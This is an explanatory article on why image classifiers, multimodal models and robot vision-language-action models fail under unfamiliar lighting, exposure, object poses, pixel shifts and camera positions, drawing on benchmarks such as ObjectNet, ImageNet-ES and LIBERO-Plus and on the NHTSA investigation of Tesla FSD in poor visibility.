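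They sorted these by exposure, measured in stops. Zero is the exposure closest to the camera's automatic choice, and each +1 doubles the light while each −1 halves it.

All 23 image classifiers did best when the exposure was within about two stops of zero. In that range, eight of the top ten matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy. Outside it, too little light hurt them more than too much. For 16 object detectors, which must also mark where each object is, too much light was worse. At the extremes, the detectors mainly missed objects, while their location errors stayed fairly low.

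Only two classifiers had an average accuracy across all exposures that was close to their ImageNet accuracy. The accuracy of the others fell by 10 to 50%, but exposure does not explain the whole drop. For example, models trained on ImageNet's older photographs often failed to recognise the modern phones on the table.

Large models trained on more images lost the least accuracy. One CLIP model, trained on two billion web images, was still more than 70% accurate at five stops below zero and at eight stops above it, where the photographs look almost completely black or white. The rule for discarding photographs ensured that the remaining ones had some contrast, which the model could evidently use. An image that looks empty to a person may therefore contain enough information to identify an object.

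Kotseruba and Tsotsos also collected the camera settings stored with about 45 million images in 13 common datasets used to train models. Between 50 and 80% of the photographs came from cameras in automatic mode, and most were probably well exposed. Very dark and very bright photographs are thus rare in training, which fits the drop in accuracy on both. The dataset behind the CLIP model had a wider range of exposures than most, but the model was also very large, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of exposure range and model size.

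Tiny changes also caused errors. Doubling the ISO and halving the shutter time leaves the exposure the same, so many of the photographs of a scene look almost identical. Even the five best classifiers gave inconsistent answers on nearly 10% of the groups of near-identical photographs, and some models did so on over 20%. This also happened with well-exposed photographs, where lost information is an unlikely explanation.

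For the human baseline, 43 people answered questions about 8,600 of the photographs, either naming the kind of object or counting the objects, sometimes with answers to choose from. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain. Thirteen open multimodal models answered the same types of question.

Averaged over all exposures, people scored 66% and the best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 77%. People did no better than chance on photographs exposed at more than three stops below zero, which looked mostly black. But on well-exposed photographs, people scored 89%, compared with 77 to 80% for the three leading models. People also beat nearly all the models on overexposed photographs.

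People would have outperformed the models overall if the researchers had included fewer dark photographs. The short display also put people at a disadvantage, especially in counting. Someone in a real dark room can keep looking while their eyes adjust, or turn on the light. The models were also small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would perform.

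### Changing the camera or changing the model

Better camera settings might prevent many of these errors without any change to the model. In the screen experiment, Baek, Park and colleagues found that ResNet-50 reached 80.1% accuracy with the best manual setting, compared with 32.2% with automatic exposure. However, they chose that setting by its accuracy on the test photographs, which nobody could do in practice.

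Baek, Han and colleagues built Lens, a system that chooses camera settings without needing the right answers. It photographs the scene with several settings, runs the model on each photograph, and keeps the one that produces the model's highest confidence in a single class. The table shows the results with all 27 settings. ResNet-50 has 26 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), OpenCLIP-h has 632 million, and DINOv2-g, which was trained on 142 million selected images, has 1.1 billion.

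| Model | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, Lens | Unlit objects, automatic | Unlit objects, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% |

For someone using ResNet-50 with automatic exposure, switching to Lens to choose the camera settings helps about as much as switching to OpenCLIP-h. Lens adds 46.5 points on the screen photographs and 25.7 on the unlit objects, while OpenCLIP-h adds 46.9 and 27.9. Switching to DINOv2-g helps more than either, particularly on the unlit objects, where it adds 45.2 points. Changing the camera's settings can therefore replace a large increase in model size, but changing the model sometimes helps more, and doing both works best.

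A single fixed setting could have achieved much of this. With the best one, the 12 models averaged 58.3% on the unlit objects, close to the 59.8% with Lens, although the researchers again needed the right answers to find it. Lens did clearly better on the screen photographs, with 85.6% against 73.4%. A fixed setting would presumably do worse outdoors, where the light varies far more than in a studio.

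Lens also takes 2.4 seconds to photograph a scene with all 27 settings, by which time a moving object may be gone. A version that uses only the 18 quickest shots needs 0.16 seconds. With ResNet-18, a smaller network, this faster version was as accurate as the full one on the screen photographs, but accuracy on the unlit objects fell from 34.6% to 25.1%. The method also relies on the model's confidence, which can be high when the model is wrong, as in the cow and camel example.

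Another option is to train the model on photographs taken under many conditions. Collecting them is slow, so Kim, Baek and Kim simulated them in *ImageNet-sES*. They trained 128 image-translation networks, each to make an ordinary picture look as if someone had photographed it with one combination of lighting and camera settings. Each network needed only about 200 pictures.

The researchers then fine-tuned ResNet-50, continuing its training on a small new set of images, and tested it on settings it had not been trained on. Its accuracy on the ImageNet-ES test set was 49.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing half of the fine-tuning images with real photographs from the screen experiment raised this to 55.5%, and replacing half with simulated ones raised it to 54.7%. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, a similar procedure raised accuracy from 12.3% to 17.6% with real photographs and to 16.0% with simulated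 ones.

Simulation therefore brought most of the benefit of real photographs, but the benefit was only about five points, while the gap between ordinary and altered pictures was 36 points. The fine-tuning set had 800 pictures, and a larger set might help more. Standard methods of digitally distorting training images barely changed accuracy on ImageNet-ES, although some helped with digitally added noise and blur.

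### Multimodal models in 2026

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 multimodal models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, on 7,183 questions about scenes a robot might encounter. The models choose an answer, point to an object or draw a box around it, but they don't move a robot. Each image is difficult because of its materials, viewpoint, arrangement or lighting, or several of these at once.

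The table gives the accuracy of three models on the images with difficult lighting.

| Model | Whole image too bright | Part too bright | Whole image too dark | Part too dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.5% | 71.3% | 60.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.4% | 65.9% | 41.8% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 45.6% | 54.1% | 44.3% | 46.6% |

These scores show that the models made many errors on badly lit images, but not that the lighting caused them. The questions differ from column to column, and there are no scores for the same scenes in good light. Boxes were also scored extremely strictly, and every answer was limited to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room to work through a hard question before answering.

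Part of the study compares accuracy on the same scenes and questions before and after image-editing models added a difficulty, such as glare or clutter. The researchers checked the edited images by hand. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 40.1% for the Qwen3.6 models and from 51.0% to 35.5% for the older Qwen3-VL models. It hardly changed for two other model families, but they had scored only 10 to 12% on the unedited images, so their accuracy could not fall by much. These figures combine all four kinds of difficulty, so the effect of lighting alone could be larger or smaller. They still show that models released in 2026 can lose a lot of accuracy when a scene becomes harder to make out.

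Wu and colleagues also tried to repair the images. A model identified the main problem in an image, an image editor tried to fix it, and the model then answered using both the original and the edited version. This raised the overall accuracy of a small Qwen model from 43.2% to 49.0%, though some correct answers became wrong after the editing. An editor can brighten a dim jug, but where glare has turned the pixels white, it can only generate plausible detail.

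### Recognising that an image is too poor to use

When the information is gone, the most useful thing a system can do is detect this and alert someone. Baek, Park and colleagues used the screen photographs to test five methods for flagging out-of-distribution inputs. One of the newest, ViM, was the best at spotting unfamiliar kinds of object, but it accepted many photographs taken with settings at which the classifier was almost always wrong. An older method that checks the classifier's confidence worked better. Methods that are good at detecting new objects may therefore miss bad lighting.

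The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating a problem of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. The system relies on cameras alone, after Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 because of four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine such incidents by March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla has since worked on an update to its software for detecting such conditions, which it estimates might have affected three of the nine incidents.

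On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pursues a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles. It was still open in July. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek, reports that NHTSA was then demanding further records from Tesla by 12 August, including material related to an internal document about radar.

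This evidence does not prove that domain shift caused the crashes. If glare turned the part of the image containing a car completely white, more training on glare would not have made the car visible. The system might have missed a faint but still distinguishable car because the conditions were unfamiliar. Telling these cases apart would require the camera images and some knowledge of Tesla's training data. NHTSA's published findings include neither, nor do they compare crash rates in clear and poor visibility.

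## Familiar objects photographed from unfamiliar angles

Unlike dimming the light, turning a jug changes its outline, brings new surfaces into view and hides others, perhaps including the handle. Adjusting brightness or contrast cannot undo these changes, so a model must either have learned what jugs look like from other sides or be able to work it out.

ImageNet contains few photographs of objects from unfamiliar angles. It draws on photographs that people share on sites like Flickr. For example, these tend to show a chair upright, from a familiar side, in the kind of room where chairs usually stand.

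### Photographs taken to order

To break these habits, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to take new photographs in their own homes for *ObjectNet*. Each worker chose an object they owned from a short list. An app then told them which of four rooms to put it in, which of 50 rotations to use, and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees.

The app showed workers a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, rather than example photographs, which might have led them to pick similar-looking objects. The box turned into the required position and then appeared over the camera's view so that the worker could line up the object with it. Most managed this to within about 20 degrees. Because the app chose the conditions at random, the room and the pose were poor clues to what the object was, and a model could not use them as shortcuts.

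Almost 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000. Many of the rejected ones showed a picture of the object on a screen, which models recognise very easily. The photographs cover 313 classes of household object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the images to train a model.

In some ways the photographs are easier than ImageNet's, since the object is usually in the centre and rarely hidden. But on the classes the two datasets share, six ImageNet models, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152 named only 29% of the objects correctly. The gap did not shrink in the newer models.

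In a preliminary test, seven people asked which objects were present answered correctly about 95% of the time. Most of the photographs they consistently got wrong showed unusual examples of the object or extreme views, such as a plate seen exactly edge-on. Like overexposure, an extreme view can remove the information needed to recognise an object.

### How much each condition mattered

Barbu and colleagues also estimated the separate effects of room, rotation and camera angle on ResNet-152. Within each class, they ranked the settings by accuracy, then averaged the rankings over all classes. The best and worst settings differed by about 20 points for rotation and about 15 each for room and camera angle.

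This method exaggerates the effects, because the ranking picks up chance differences as well as real ones. A shared class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. If the model's true accuracy on a class were 29% in every room, the best and worst rooms would still differ by about 15 points on average by chance. For the three camera angles, the gap would be about 10 points. These gaps are smaller for classes that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. Part of the measured effect may therefore be real, but the published figures do not show how much.

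The researchers also made a one-time exception to their own rule and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the photographs. With eight images per shared class, accuracy on the remaining photographs rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 it reached 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. Adapting to the general look of the new photographs therefore seems to solve only a small part of the problem. The last layer can only combine what the earlier layers detect, and those layers may respond differently to a chair lying on its back than to an upright one.

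### Removing the clutter

The photographs also differ from ImageNet's in ways the app did not control. For example, many show several objects, while most ImageNet pictures show one. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave the models only the contents of the box.

Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the original study. When Borji ran both the full photographs and the boxes through his own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes, but his scores on the full photographs were lower than the original study's. The gain was especially large for bananas, where accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

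Clutter and object size therefore explain a considerable part of the original drop, since cropping also makes the object larger in the image. However, the boxes gave the models some help they would not get in use, because Borji knew which object to draw a box around. The remaining gap was still large, at roughly 25 to 35 points measured against the original figures. Borji calculated that even a 25-point gain over the best original result would not close it.

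He also looked through the photographs and found many of them hard even for people. This is compatible with the 95% score, since 5% of 50,000 is 2,500. The people who checked the photographs for ObjectNet were told to reject only clear violations, so that the collection would not favour images that are easy for humans.

### Poses missing from the training data

Even a cropped ObjectNet photograph differs from an ImageNet one in many ways. Researchers can use computer graphics to change only the pose. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, against a plain background.

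"Strike (with) a Pose" first tested whether the artificial look of its pictures would reduce the accuracy of Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. The network was 83% accurate on 36 ordinary views of each object, slightly better than on real ImageNet photographs. The researchers then placed each object at random positions, distances and rotations within the camera's view. For the median object, the network was right in only 3.09% of these poses.

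The often-quoted figure of 97% misclassified covers more than rotation. Some of the random poses put the object far away, where it looks small, and the correct answers were concentrated among the closer ones. The figure is also not an estimate of the error rate on real roads, where buses are almost always upright.

In a second experiment, the researchers separated the causes by starting from poses the network had classified correctly and changing one thing at a time to a random new value.

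| What changed | Share of new poses misclassified |
|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% |
| Height in the picture | 49% |
| Distance | 81% |
| Turning left or right (yaw) | 69% |
| Tilting forwards or backwards (pitch) | 83% |
| Tipping to one side (roll) | 81% |

Rotation alone made the network fail on most of the new poses. The smallest turn that produced an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees. Across all poses, the network did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side, as expected if unfamiliar views cause the errors.

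The researchers also report that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 got confidently wrong. This is not strong evidence that the models share a weakness, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses.

One possible remedy is to add the missing poses to the training data. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus images of the 30 objects in poses that had caused errors. Its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned to recognise one particular bus from all sides, which helped it little with a different bus. Most classes had only one 3D model, so the network could have memorised details such as the paintwork. To recognise buses in general from unfamiliar angles, it would need training images of many buses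 in many poses.

### People and later models on rotated objects

People might also find an upside-down fire truck hard to recognize. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 everyday objects upright and in unusual rotations. They asked people and models to choose between two names for each picture, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

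| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The selection of pictures put the models at a disadvantage. The researchers chose 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them, and networks tend to make similar mistakes. On the other 51, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%, while people were still nearly perfect. The gap between people and classifiers is therefore real, but smaller than it appears in the table.

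The classifiers were between 91% and 100% accurate when the objects were within 10 degrees of upright. This is compatible with the earlier study, where turns of 8 to 10 degrees caused errors, because those turns started from random poses that the network happened to classify correctly, and many of those poses may already have been borderline. The network in that study also had to choose among 1,000 classes instead of two.

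People needed time to do well. When they saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, they were about as accurate as the classifiers, though they made different mistakes. When they had unlimited time, they took two seconds on average. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain uses the extra time to process the image repeatedly. These classifiers cannot do that because they pass each image through their layers once.

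Gemini 1.5 Flash recognized objects in unusual poses almost as well as people did, so by 2024 not every model failed in this way. Google has not published enough about the model's training to show whether the data included more unusual poses or the model generalized better to unfamiliar ones.

### Why a shift of one pixel can change the answer

A network can also change its answer after a picture moves by a single pixel, which poses missing from the training data cannot explain. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) explains why such a small shift affects convolutional networks, even though it should not.

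Each filter in a convolutional network acts roughly like a detector for some part, such as a dog's nose. It scans the whole image and produces a grid of responses showing where the part is. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the responses move with it. Many networks end by adding up each grid, and the total does not depend on where the nose was. A network made only of such steps would give the same answer after any shift that kept the whole object in the picture.

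Real networks also use subsampling. After some layers, they keep only every second response in each direction, which leaves a quarter of the numbers to process. The table shows how this can affect a detector that responds only when the part is exactly in the centre of its field. For simplicity, the table uses one row of seven positions, and subsampling keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh.

| Step | Part at position 4 | Total | Part at position 3 | Total |
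|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's responses | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Subsampled directly | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| Blurred instead | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Blurred, then subsampled | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| Values below 5 set to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

In the second row, the nose has vanished from only one of the two versions. This is aliasing, the same effect that makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films. It happens when samples are too far apart to capture a signal's fastest variation. According to the sampling theorem, samples must be at least twice as frequent as that variation to preserve the signal.

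Blurring before subsampling is the standard remedy in signal processing. It spreads the response over several positions, so the samples add up to the same total wherever the part is, as the fourth row shows. But networks also contain nonlinear steps, such as setting small values to zero. In the last row, such a step removes the two 4s and keeps the 6, so the totals differ again. Blurring alone cannot guarantee that small shifts won't change a network's output.

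The final layer uses these totals to score each class. If the nose detector's total drops to zero, the score for "dog" falls, and another class may overtake it. The effect builds up over many layers. In the network InceptionResNetV2, the final responses are spaced 60 pixels apart in each direction, so the output is exactly invariant only to shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one shift in 3,600.

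Using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Azulay and Weiss found that moving an ordinary crop by one pixel, a shift people cannot see, changed the label 6% of the time in one published version of ResNet-50 and 14% of the time in another. When they shrank the pictures and placed them on a black background, the rates rose to 20% and 29%.

### What training on shifted pictures teaches

Networks usually train on randomly placed crops of each picture, so they see the same object in slightly different positions. But the training objective rewards them for ignoring these shifts only in pictures like those they train on. Azulay and Weiss found that ImageNet's pictures are very uniform in how they frame objects. In almost all the photographs of Tibetan terriers, for instance, the dog's face is in close-up near the centre.

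They then compared each test picture with its ten closest matches in the training set. A one-pixel shift hardly ever changed the label of pictures with very similar matches, but it changed the label of the least typical pictures nearly 30% of the time. Aliasing therefore does the most harm where there are few similar training pictures, so an unusual photograph of a dog is both harder to recognise and more likely to change label after a small shift.

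None of the tested remedies fully solved the problem. Predictions from networks with added blurring still changed about 15% of the time on small pictures with a black background. Training on more kinds of altered pictures helped mainly with those kinds. Removing all subsampling made a small network exactly invariant, but seemed to require too much computation for pictures of normal size.

Aliasing probably explains little of the drop on ObjectNet. A one-pixel shift can correct a wrong answer as well as spoil a right one, and there is no reason to expect objects in one test set to sit at worse pixel positions than those in another. Aliasing makes answers inconsistent more than it lowers average accuracy. This inconsistency can still be a serious problem in video, where a label may flicker from frame to frame.

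Newer models are less sensitive to changes in camera angle, but they are still affected. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a tiny turn of the camera by removing one column of pixels from one side of the picture and adding a new one on the other. They tested OpenCLIP, a CLIP model trained on two billion images, and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. Both models divide the image into square patches, so a shift of one pixel changes the contents of every patch.

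| Model | A random one-pixel shift changes the label | At least one such shift changes the label | At least one such shift changes the closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |

For the last column, the researchers used the model's internal description of the picture to find the most similar of about 1,300 other images from the same class, and checked whether the result changed. This test is very sensitive because several of those images may be almost equally similar. The figure of about 40% matters to anyone who uses the model to search for images, but it does not mean that the model mislabels 40% of slightly shifted pictures.

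Shifman and Weiss also offer a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the picture, and the model receives only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, the same crop usually still has the highest score, so the model receives the same pixels as before. Even a rule based on a random filter works. With DINOv2, it reduced the share of pictures whose closest match changed after a shift from 37.6% to 5.3%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The method helps only with shifts, because turning an object changes its pixels whichever crop is chosen.

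### ObjectNet scores in 2025

Accuracy on ObjectNet has risen greatly since 2019. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Meta models trained on billions of captioned web images. An intermediate version, which like CLIP classified images without training on the specific task, scored 85.8% on ObjectNet, compared with 83.3% on ImageNet and 77.8% on ImageNetV2.

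The ObjectNet score covers only the classes shared with ImageNet, so it is roughly comparable to ResNet-152's 29% but doesn't measure performance on ObjectNet's other 200 classes. It also isn't evidence that odd angles have become easier than normal ones, because ImageNet includes many dog breeds that are hard to tell apart, while the shared classes are mostly quite distinct household objects.

Much of the gain probably comes from larger and more varied training data, since billions of web images must include far more badly framed snapshots than ImageNet does. The training method also mattered. When Bolya and colleagues added heavy random cropping, changes in brightness and colour, and mirroring, accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 2.4 points, while the average across six test sets, including ObjectNet, rose by only 0.7. Further training on videos with their titles and descriptions raised the intermediate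 version's ObjectNet score to 87.1% but left its ImageNet score almost unchanged. This may be because videos often show an object from changing angles, but the comparison does not isolate that cause.

### Combining several views in 2026

Recognising an object from an odd angle is different from understanding where things are in a scene. A person assembling a chair may know what each part is and still have to look from several sides to see whether the backrest is straight. *MultiView-Bench* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 Claude, Gemini and GPT models on this kind of spatial reasoning. Its questions name the objects, so it does not test object naming.

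Each computer-generated scene contains objects such as cubes and cones, with coloured rods marking three axes. The model receives six pictures taken from around the scene. For each axis, it must classify one object as lying in the positive direction from another, in the negative direction or level with it. There are 27 possible answers, so guessing would be right 3.7% of the time. The table shows results for the hardest version, in which the object can be anywhere around the central one.

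| Model | One view | Six views |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 63.3% |

A single view often doesn't show enough to determine the answer, so low scores in the first column are expected. All eight newer models improved with six views, by an average of 25.5 points, which shows that they can combine information from different angles. The best model still got more than a third of the scenes wrong.

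Judging by their written reasoning, the models identified the objects and correctly described what was to the left or right in a picture, but then misread which way an axis pointed. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models were defaulting to the axis directions usual in textbooks, and tested this by rotating the axes in a simpler version with three flat views.

The older models' results fit that explanation well. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 23% to 0% when the axes were turned by 180 degrees, as one would expect if it did not use the rods. The newer models scored lower at 135 degrees than at 180. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.7% with the usual axes, 66.0% at 135 degrees and 82.3% at 180 degrees, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.0%, 37.0% and 72.0%. These models seem to use the rods but have trouble when the axes run diagonally across the picture.

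Choosing the views can also help. The researchers built a system in which one model picks the next camera position, another evaluates the picture, and a running estimate for each axis determines when to stop. Using at most six pictures, the system raised GPT-5's accuracy on the hardest version from 49% to 61%. It also used more computation than a single answer, so part of the gain may come from repeated evaluations rather than better viewpoints.

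## Robot arms after the camera or the lamp is moved

A robot that puts away a jug must locate it exactly as well as identify it. If its gripper closes five centimetres to one side, the task fails. A change of view that would barely affect an image classifier can therefore stop a robot arm from working.

### Learning from demonstrations

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model by taking a model that can already interpret images and text and training it on recordings of robots at work. Typically, a person steers the arm by remote control through a task, such as putting a lemon in a bowl, while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. Each moment of the recording becomes a training example. The input is the images, the written instruction and often the joint positions, and the label is the next short series of movements. A movement generally consists of seven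 numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and demonstrated movements.

Models that control robot arms can be pretrained on recordings from many robots and cameras. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, was trained on more than 970,000 recordings. But to get good results on a particular robot, developers usually fine-tune the model on demonstrations from that robot, often recorded with a fixed camera.

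The images show where objects are relative to the camera, but the commands usually describe movements relative to the robot's base. Converting one into the other requires the camera's position and direction, which the model does not receive. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) explains that training therefore builds the conversion for the training camera into the model's parameters.

A simplified example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a camera looks straight down at the centre of a table. An object X metres to the right of the centre appears u pixels to the right of the centre of the image, where

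u = f × X / Z

Here Z is the height of the camera, say 1 metre, and f depends on the lens, say 200 pixels. A cup 20 cm to the right appears at 40 pixels, so the model learns to reach 20 cm when the cup appears there. If someone bumps the camera 5 cm to the right, the cup appears at 30 pixels, and the arm reaches only 15 cm. If someone instead raises the camera to 1.25 metres, the cup appears at 32 pixels, and the arm stops 4 cm short. Moving a lamp would change the cup's colours and shadow, but the cup would still appear at 40 pixels.

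A model could avoid the first error by comparing the cup's position with the gripper's, since both shift by the same number of pixels. This comparison would not be enough if someone turned the camera, because a move to the right in the image would no longer be a move to the robot's right. The model would then also have to infer the camera's direction, for example from the robot's base. All these rules fit demonstrations from one fixed camera equally well, so training on those demonstrations does little to favor the more general rules.

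Moving the camera can cause more than covariate shift. When the cup appeared at 30 pixels in the image, the arm used to have to reach 15 cm, and now it has to reach 20 cm. The correct action for the same input has therefore changed, unless something else in the image reveals where the camera is.

### Seven kinds of change in simulation

Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many models succeed more than 95% of the time. However, as *APT* (2026) points out, LIBERO uses the same tasks, objects and style of instruction for training and testing, so a high score does not show that a model can generalise.

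In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in simulation on altered versions of these tasks. For the camera test, they moved the outside camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene, or tilted it by 2 to 10 degrees. For the lighting test, they varied the light's colour, direction and highlights, and switched shadows on or off. They also changed the arm's starting pose, the instruction's wording, the object layout and the background textures, and added blur and other image noise. The table shows success rates for five of the models.

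| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Starting pose | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 37.2% | 81.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 43.7% | 73.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 6.6% | 61.0% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 24.8% | 63.3% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 26.8% |

Averaged over the ten models, success fell by 62 percentage points when the camera changed, 60 when the starting pose changed and 30 when the lighting changed. The smaller effect of lighting makes sense if the models depend on where objects appear in the image. Some models were still very sensitive to lighting, and OpenVLA failed at almost every task when it changed.

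Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were large, such as doubling the camera's distance. Larger changes reduce performance much more. In separate tests on LIBERO, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *AnyCamVLA* that π0.5, a later version of π0, succeeded 92.4% of the time after small camera changes, 72.2% after medium ones and 45.0% after large ones of up to 15 cm and 60 degrees.

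The wrist camera explains some of the differences in the table. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses one camera outside the robot and another on its wrist, and the camera test moved only the outside one, so the wrist view stayed familiar. Without the wrist camera, the model's success rate under camera changes was 43 points lower. But a wrist camera does not guarantee robustness, since π0 also uses one and its success rate fell to 15.8%. π0-fast, a related model that encodes movements differently, did far better, but the test does not show why.

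Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes and consistently found lower success rates than they would expect if the effects were independent. For example, if one change left a robot with 80% of its normal success rate and another left it with 50%, independent effects would leave it with 40% when both occurred.

### What the models rely on

To check whether models could succeed on LIBERO by replaying memorised movements, Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black one. Success fell to nearly zero, so the models were using the images. When the researchers blacked out only the outside camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time, so the close-up view alone is often enough. This may be why changes in lighting did little harm to several models, since they alter the wrist view less than the view of the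 whole scene.

Models that use their camera images may still not use them to find the right object. Fei and colleagues split layout changes into adding unfamiliar objects to the scene and moving the target object. Several models, including π0, performed only slightly worse with the added objects but much worse when the target moved. This suggests that those models had learned where the target usually was, and that clutter was not their main problem.

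*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) offers stronger evidence for this. In one group of ten LIBERO tasks, the target is in the centre of the scene in five and at the top right in the other five. The researchers told the models to "pick up the cream cheese" whenever the target was in the centre and to "pick up the alphabet soup" whenever it was at the top right, whatever the target actually was. Four models, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, still picked up the target 86 to 99% of the time, but all four failed every time when the researchers moved the targets elsewhere. The models had learned a location rule that worked throughout training, like the network that told stars from moons by their location.

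Rewording the instructions lowered success by only 25 points on average, and by 16 for OpenVLA-OFT. That could mean the models understand varied wording or make little use of the instructions. To find out which, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions. On one group of tasks its success hardly changed, which good language understanding cannot explain. They also changed the goal, for instance from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm usually carried out the original task.

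The robot models π0 and π0.5 seem to use the instruction mainly when the images do not show what the task is, so Fei and colleagues go too far in concluding that models tend to ignore instructions completely. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0 still succeeded 26% of the time and π0.5 47%, but on tasks where the same scene can have several goals, they succeeded only 2% and 11% of the time.

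### Correcting the view

In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that fails after a camera moves still has the skill the task requires, but the new images do not connect properly to that skill.

They worked with π0.5, whose visual encoder turns each patch of an image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features. The rest of the model uses these features to decide how to move. The researchers left the whole model unchanged and added a simple correction between the two parts:

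corrected feature = (1 + γ) × feature + β

Each of the 2,048 features has its own γ and β, which stay the same for every patch and every image. This adds 4,096 adjustable numbers to a model with about 3.3 billion parameters. Training the added numbers on one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint raised the success rate from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger adjustment inside the visual encoder, with 4.7 million parameters, reached 90.8%, and adjusting parts of the whole model, with 467 million parameters, reached 90.3%.

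About 4,000 numbers seem far too few to store the skills for 40 tasks, so the model must already have contained most of what the tasks require. Where the correction acts also matters. Li and colleagues also tried adding 131,000 adjustable numbers as extra inputs. Averaged over changes in camera, lighting, texture and noise, the unadapted model succeeded 83.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% with the extra inputs and 90.5% with the simple correction.

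However, the skill the model retains may be narrow. The correction was trained and tested on the same LIBERO tasks, in which objects tend to be in familiar places, so it might only need to match each new image to a situation from the model's training. The wrist camera also stayed in place, so the correction did not have to recover all the necessary information from the moved camera's images.

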